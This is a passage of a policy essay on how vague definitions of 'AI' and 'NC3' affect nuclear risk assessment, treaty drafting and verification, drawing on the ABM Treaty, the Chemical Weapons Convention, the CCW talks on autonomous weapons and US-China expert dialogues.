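Foreign governments also hear vague statements about AI, and they have stronger reasons to assume the worst. The Federation's participants worried that states would wrongly believe a rival had connected its early warning to an automated launch system, and that this could lead to escalation. Shanahan warns that even the perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising.

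Suppose an official announces that a country is "integrating AI into NC3" and means only software that forecasts demand for spare parts. An analyst abroad has to consider everything the phrase could cover, including a system that retaliates without a human crew. If the analyst wrongly assumes it means maintenance software, their government might take a risk in a crisis without knowing that a machine would respond, whereas wrongly assuming automated launch would at first cause only unnecessary alarm. A cautious analyst will therefore lean towards the worse reading. Their government may then put its missiles on higher alert, and the announcing country will see the alert without knowing that its own wording caused it.

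Unclear definitions could plausibly distort risk assessment, but the evidence is indirect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, writing about conventional weapons, argue that uncertainty about AI weapons has already fed an arms race, because policymakers who cannot judge what the weapons do may overestimate them to avoid investing too little. Schwartz and Horowitz found that automated threats did not make the British public see Russia as significantly more threatening than equally explicit threats under human control did. They suggest that alarm was already so high that it had little room to rise.

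If fewer MPs would defy an automated threat, as the results suggest, a government might gain from letting rivals suspect that it had automated its forces. A vague phrase would let it hint at this without building anything. The hint might not work as well as an actual system, because respondents in the experiment read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on.

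Worst-case thinking can also arise without unclear definitions. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, biased data in the KGB's VRYAN program contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Better definitions would not have helped, because Soviet leaders already expected an attack.

### Is secrecy the bigger problem?

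A sceptic could argue that government secrecy matters much more than terminology. Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*, an opinion column from November 2026, complains that the Pentagon's major AI contracts are secret and that outsiders can only infer their contents from vague disclosures. A clear definition would not reveal what those contracts contain, and a government could still lie about them.

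Precise promises make deception riskier than vague ones do, although a rival foreign ministry that distrusts a vague promise will probably distrust a precise one too. A government that says "AI supports our nuclear forces under human control" can mean almost anything without technically lying. If it says instead that no trained model alters data from more than one warning sensor, a single such model would make the statement false. The more precise statement would also reveal little about the sensors themselves.

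Secrecy is also the larger obstacle to finding a shared model. Hays identifies excessive compartmentalisation and proprietary software as barriers to accountability for AI systems. An assessor with clearance for the satellite and the radar, but not for the network between them, might never learn that the model exists. A wider definition of NC3 would help only if it also gave the assessor the right to inspect the systems it added.

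But secrecy doesn't explain why specialists working largely from public sources call the same warning software AI, automation and semi-automated technology. Nor does it explain why a survey about automated launch was treated as evidence about all of NC3, since the researchers published their methods in full. People outside government can fix both problems now, and the Federation notes that conceptual work on AI and decision time does not need classified information. Separating the software from its label would also let people with access ask a more useful question than whether NC3 contains AI.

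## How definitions shape guidance and treaty texts

An assessor who finds "AI in NC3" too vague can replace it with a description of the software. Governments cannot change the wording of a signed treaty on their own, and may have to work with it for decades. Domestic texts are easier to correct. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023 without any other country's consent. Congress could add a definition of AI to section 1638, its policy on AI and nuclear safeguards, in the next defence bill.

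### Definitions in older treaties

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly limited defences against long-range missiles. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of such systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The negotiators knew that lasers or other technologies might one day do the same job, so they added an agreed statement that the two governments would discuss specific limits on systems "based on other physical principles" if these appeared.

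That seemed to settle the matter until the Reagan administration began research on a missile defence that might put lasers in orbit. In October 1985 the administration announced a new reading of the treaty. Under the traditional reading, the three items in Article II were examples of what ABM systems contained in 1972, so a space laser that shot down missiles was an ABM system and Article V banned testing it. Under the new reading, the three items were the whole definition, so a laser fell outside Article V. Only the agreed statement applied, and officials took it to restrict deployment but not development or testing.

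The administration called its reading legally justified but said it would keep the programme within the traditional reading. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the secret negotiating record and rejected the new reading in 1987, and Congress withheld money for tests that went beyond the traditional one. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

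The trouble came from not stating plainly whether the list of 1972 technology gave examples or set a limit. Naming the technology did no harm in itself, since inspectors need something concrete to look for. A text that defined AI as "systems currently based on neural networks" would lead to the same dispute as soon as another technique came into use, and the government that had the new technique would probably favour the narrower reading.

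The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 avoids this problem by combining a broad definition with lists of named chemicals, called schedules. The definition counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine. Inspectors work mainly from the schedules. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, no schedule listed it, but the definition already covered it. The member states added Novichoks to the schedules the following year.

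A treaty on NC3 could copy this structure, with a broad definition by function and an annex of named systems. But laboratories anywhere can identify a chemical on a schedule, while nuclear states keep their lists of NC3 systems secret. They might agree to an annex naming types of equipment, such as "satellites that detect missile launches", instead of particular satellites.

### The definition of autonomous weapons

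Governments have been discussing weapons that choose their own targets in Geneva for more than a decade, and have spent much of that time defining them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention does not cover nuclear weapons, but every nuclear-armed state except North Korea belongs to it, and the same governments would have to agree on similar definitions in a text on nuclear weapons.

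Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe two disputes from 2025 over how to define lethal autonomous weapon systems. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the name. Most states wanted to drop it, because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and the word might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, and warned that without "identify" it could cover ordinary guided missiles. Most others thought selecting a target already includes identifying it, so the extra word could only narrow the rule. Bruun and colleagues trace both disputes to states' interests in how many weapons a future rule would cover.

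According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the chair's earlier draft referred only to weapons that "can select and engage a target". By December, the government experts had provisionally agreed on the wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which refers to weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A note added that a system still meets the definition if it can be used without killing anyone.

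The experts changed the wording again before they adopted their final report on 5 September 2026. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report that quotes the news agency AFP, describes the core of the definition as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and strike a target by force without human intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, so a weapon counts because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose or main function.

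In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which seems to exclude weapons that attack only targets people have already picked, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon is still covered by the definition if people specify only a type of target and the weapon finds the individual targets itself.

Drafters of nuclear texts could borrow the capability test. It would stop a government from exempting an AI agent by calling it a planning aid if the agent could also send orders. Drafters should be more careful with the phrase about groups of targets. Like the wording of the Pentagon's directive, it would probably exempt an uncrewed retaliation system whose targets people had set in advance.

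The definition of autonomous weapons does not depend on AI. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that not every autonomous weapon uses it. Governments therefore avoided having to define AI, but still spent years on the definition of the weapons. A text on AI in NC3 would need to define both AI and NC3.

Once the experts had nearly agreed on how to define the weapons, they argued over other wording. The chair deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria regretted the deletion of the paragraph, which had dealt with manufacturing among other things. The final text also dropped references to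 predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that it read the references to control and human judgement as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant human control over a weapon. Russia told a later meeting that each state should decide on its own forms of control (transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The agreed definition therefore settled which weapons the text covers, but not what governments have to do about them.

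The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The experts will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

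### Attempts at a shared vocabulary

Governments can also agree on terms before they agree on rules. In 2015 the five recognised nuclear powers published the *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms*, prepared by a working group led by China. It predates the current debate about AI in nuclear forces, and the terms used in that debate now need shared definitions too. In 2023 Saltini reported that all five powers accepted keeping humans "in the loop" in nuclear decisions, but that it was unclear how far they meant the same thing. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) still listed "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "meaningful human control" among the terms that lack a clear shared meaning. A new edition of the glossary would be an obvious place to define them.

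An unofficial effort has gone further on AI. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. The teams met regularly in neutral countries under two American administrations, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). They have compiled a glossary of AI terms. The glossary is not binding, but officials in later negotiations can start from translations that specialists on both sides have already debated.

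The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports on proposals that two experts published for their governments in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems autonomously. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents, because one country's defensive software might respond to suspicious activity in a way that the other mistakes for an attack.

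Jiang urged the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they could not use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a brief for a research network, he acknowledges that experts first need more research on real military uses to establish what such control looks like in practice. A workable definition would probably have to specify who is in control, what evidence they can see, how long they have to question it, and whether they can refuse.

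Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, and the hotline has sceptics. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials did not answer American calls over the "spy balloon" in February 2023, and that they wait for their leaders to settle a position, which may take days. A shared definition would avoid this problem because its usefulness does not depend on anyone answering a call during a crisis.

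Officials could take up this work in at least two places. In May 2026, CNAS (2026) proposed moving American and Chinese talks on AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research opened a centre on AI, peace and security in summer 2026 with money from all five recognised nuclear powers, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Its director, Robin Geiss, said that AI is entering so many areas, including early warning, that it is hard to tell at what point people lose control.

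### Promises about a rival's network

Most commitments in this field concern a government's own nuclear forces. Sisson and Jiang also propose limits on what a government may do to another country's nuclear forces, which would change who gains from a wide definition of NC3.

A broad definition of NC3 can restrict or protect the network's owner, depending on the promise. If a government promises to keep AI out of its own NC3, a broader definition requires it to give up more software. If it promises not to attack a rival's NC3, a broader definition puts more of the rival's equipment off limits. This is an inference from how the two promises work, not a lesson from an actual negotiation.

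*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that integrating NC3 is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's plan to link all its forces. If every network that feeds nuclear decision-makers counted as NC3, the United States would not accept a promise to restrict AI in NC3, because the plan's purpose is to process data with AI. Under the same definition, China would object to a promise not to attack NC3, because it would put much of the American conventional command network off limits to Chinese hackers.

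Each government will therefore be tempted to define NC3 narrowly in a text that limits its own software and widely in one that protects its satellites. Negotiators could resist this by putting both promises in one treaty with one definition, so that widening the term to protect satellites would also widen the limits on software. This would not balance the interests exactly, because a country with many dual-use systems has more to protect and could route ordinary military traffic through an NC3 satellite to shelter that traffic.

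Limiting protection to equipment that serves only nuclear forces would remove that temptation. But it would leave the infrared warning satellites exposed, and an attack on those could easily convince a leader that a nuclear strike was coming.

A promise not to attack NC3 also requires more openness. A government can keep AI out of its own NC3 without telling anyone what the network contains, but its rivals cannot avoid systems that they do not know are nuclear. Listing the protected systems would also show rivals what to target. The United States and the Soviet Union partly avoided this problem in their 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which described systems by function and named no equipment. They promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with missile warning systems or related communications, if it could create a risk of war. This only required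 them to report interference, which is easier to accept than a ban on causing it.

Sisson's and Jiang's proposals, as *The Straits Times* reports them, also stop short of a ban. Both concern attacks that a machine starts by itself, so an officer could still order an attack. The definition would matter even then, because an AI agent inside a conventional network might not recognise that one of the servers also relays nuclear warnings. The people who send the agent would have to set limits that allow for that mistake.

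### What inspectors could check

Arms control inspectors have usually measured physical things. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads, and independent experts could confirm the readings against an objective standard.

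Nothing comparable exists for AI. Satellites cannot help, because the same computer can run hand-coded rules one day and a neural network the next. Even an inspector who had read the whole program would have to start again after the next update. Fujimoto and Benz add that research on the inner workings of neural networks is not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

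Inspectors might do better to check the people and hardware around the software. No nuclear state has agreed to any of the following possible methods for NC3.

A host government could stage an exercise in which the warning system receives a simulated attack while foreign observers watch. The observers would see whether anything moves before a person acts, and whether officers can call up the original sensor data. They would not need to know how the software works. But the host could change a setting after the observers left, so the demonstration would prove little about how the system works the next day.

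Some safeguards are physical. If a launch order can leave a command post only when two officers turn keys, an inspector can trace the wiring from the keys to the transmitter and confirm that no computer can bypass the keys. Rewiring takes longer than updating software and is harder to hide, although a state could still build a second line elsewhere.

Governments could also exchange cryptographic hashes of their software. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash. A state could hand over the hash and keep the program secret. If inspectors later calculated the hash of the installed program and got a different result, they would know that someone had altered it. Inspectors could not learn from a matching hash what the program does or whether another copy runs elsewhere, and routine security updates would change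 the hash every few weeks.

The neutron detectors worked partly because they measured one property relevant to the treaty and revealed little else. A rule on NC3 is easier to verify if its main requirement is something an observer can see, such as a key or a display of raw data. This is a good reason to write rules about what people do. It also counts against Lin's view that even very intrusive inspections would fail, though Lin was writing about limits on what the AI itself may do, which are very hard to check.

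### Three model clauses

The three main views on what a rule should cover lead to quite different texts. The clauses below are invented examples, each about as short as its approach allows.

- **Launch decision only:** No nuclear weapon may be launched unless a person orders it after the event that prompts the launch.
- **Whole system:** A person must be able to check and overrule any system that warns of attack, informs leaders about nuclear use or carries their orders.
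- **Function and risk:** No software may order a launch. Warning software needs a check that uses separate data. Software that advises on nuclear use needs testing for that task. Other uses are free.

| Test system | Launch decision only | Whole system | Function and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion program | Permits | Permits if officers can see the original sensor data; otherwise forbids | Permits with a check outside the merged data |
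| Launch detector | Permits | Permits if officers can compare its alerts with the readings; otherwise forbids | Permits with a second sensor of a different type |
| Intelligence summariser | Permits | Unclear: it informs analysts and only sometimes leaders | Unclear: it needs testing only if summaries count as advice on nuclear use |
| Parts forecaster | Permits | Permits, unless its forecasts tell leaders which missiles will work | Permits |
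| Retaliation system | Forbids without a crew; probably permits with one | Forbids without a crew; unclear with one | Forbids without a crew; with one, requires a separate check that an attack has happened |

All three clauses forbid the uncrewed retaliation system and would normally permit the parts forecaster. The first clause is the clearest to apply, mainly because it permits nearly everything. The other two impose conditions on warning software but leave the summariser's status unclear.

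Neither AI nor NC3 appears in any of the clauses. If a drafter changed "any system" in the second clause to "any AI system" and defined AI as software that learns from data, the clause would no longer cover the fusion program or the original Perimeter. Without the AI label, though, the clause applies to every old warning computer, and a government would have to check them all before signing.

Small changes in wording can also put the wrong country in breach. With a crew in the bunker, the retaliation system probably complies with the first clause, because the duty officers give the order after the attack. A drafter could close this gap by replacing "a person" with "the head of state or government". But Britain would then be in breach, because the prime minister's instructions to submarine commanders are in letters written before any attack.

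### What vagueness costs

Diplomats often leave a term undefined on purpose so that each government can sign without giving up its own interpretation. Insisting on definitions first, as Russia did over resolution 80/23, can be a way to avoid any commitment. A vague term also stays useful longer than a precise one, which matters when the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

The ABM Treaty used an undefined term successfully. In Article XII, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which the treaty did not define. Both governments understood the phrase to include spy satellites, although the United States did not officially admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978. The vague wording allowed both to sign without publicly acknowledging the satellites, and it covered later generations of satellites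 without an amendment.

The same treaty therefore had one loose phrase that lasted and another, "currently consisting of", that led to years of dispute. The most likely explanation is that both governments wanted their satellites left alone, so neither had a reason to read the first phrase narrowly. The Reagan administration, however, had a programme that the usual reading of the second phrase would have restricted. Two phrases from one treaty cannot establish a general rule, but they give some reason to ask who would gain later from a narrow reading.

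By that test, the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi does little harm by leaving AI undefined, because neither government seems to have a reason to read it narrowly. The same omission would do much more harm in a rule about warning or decision support, where governments are already buying software. Each government could interpret an unclear rule in whatever way allowed its purchases, and correcting the text later would require the consent of any government that had benefited. Austria raised the same danger in the Geneva talks, warning that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

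Drafters can define AI loosely if a rule states exactly who must see which evidence and when they must decide, because whether a program counts as AI then matters less. Governments that cannot agree even on those requirements could record their interpretations when they sign, as Turkey did. If each government also stated how it would apply the text to a few example systems, the others would learn of disagreements before a crisis.
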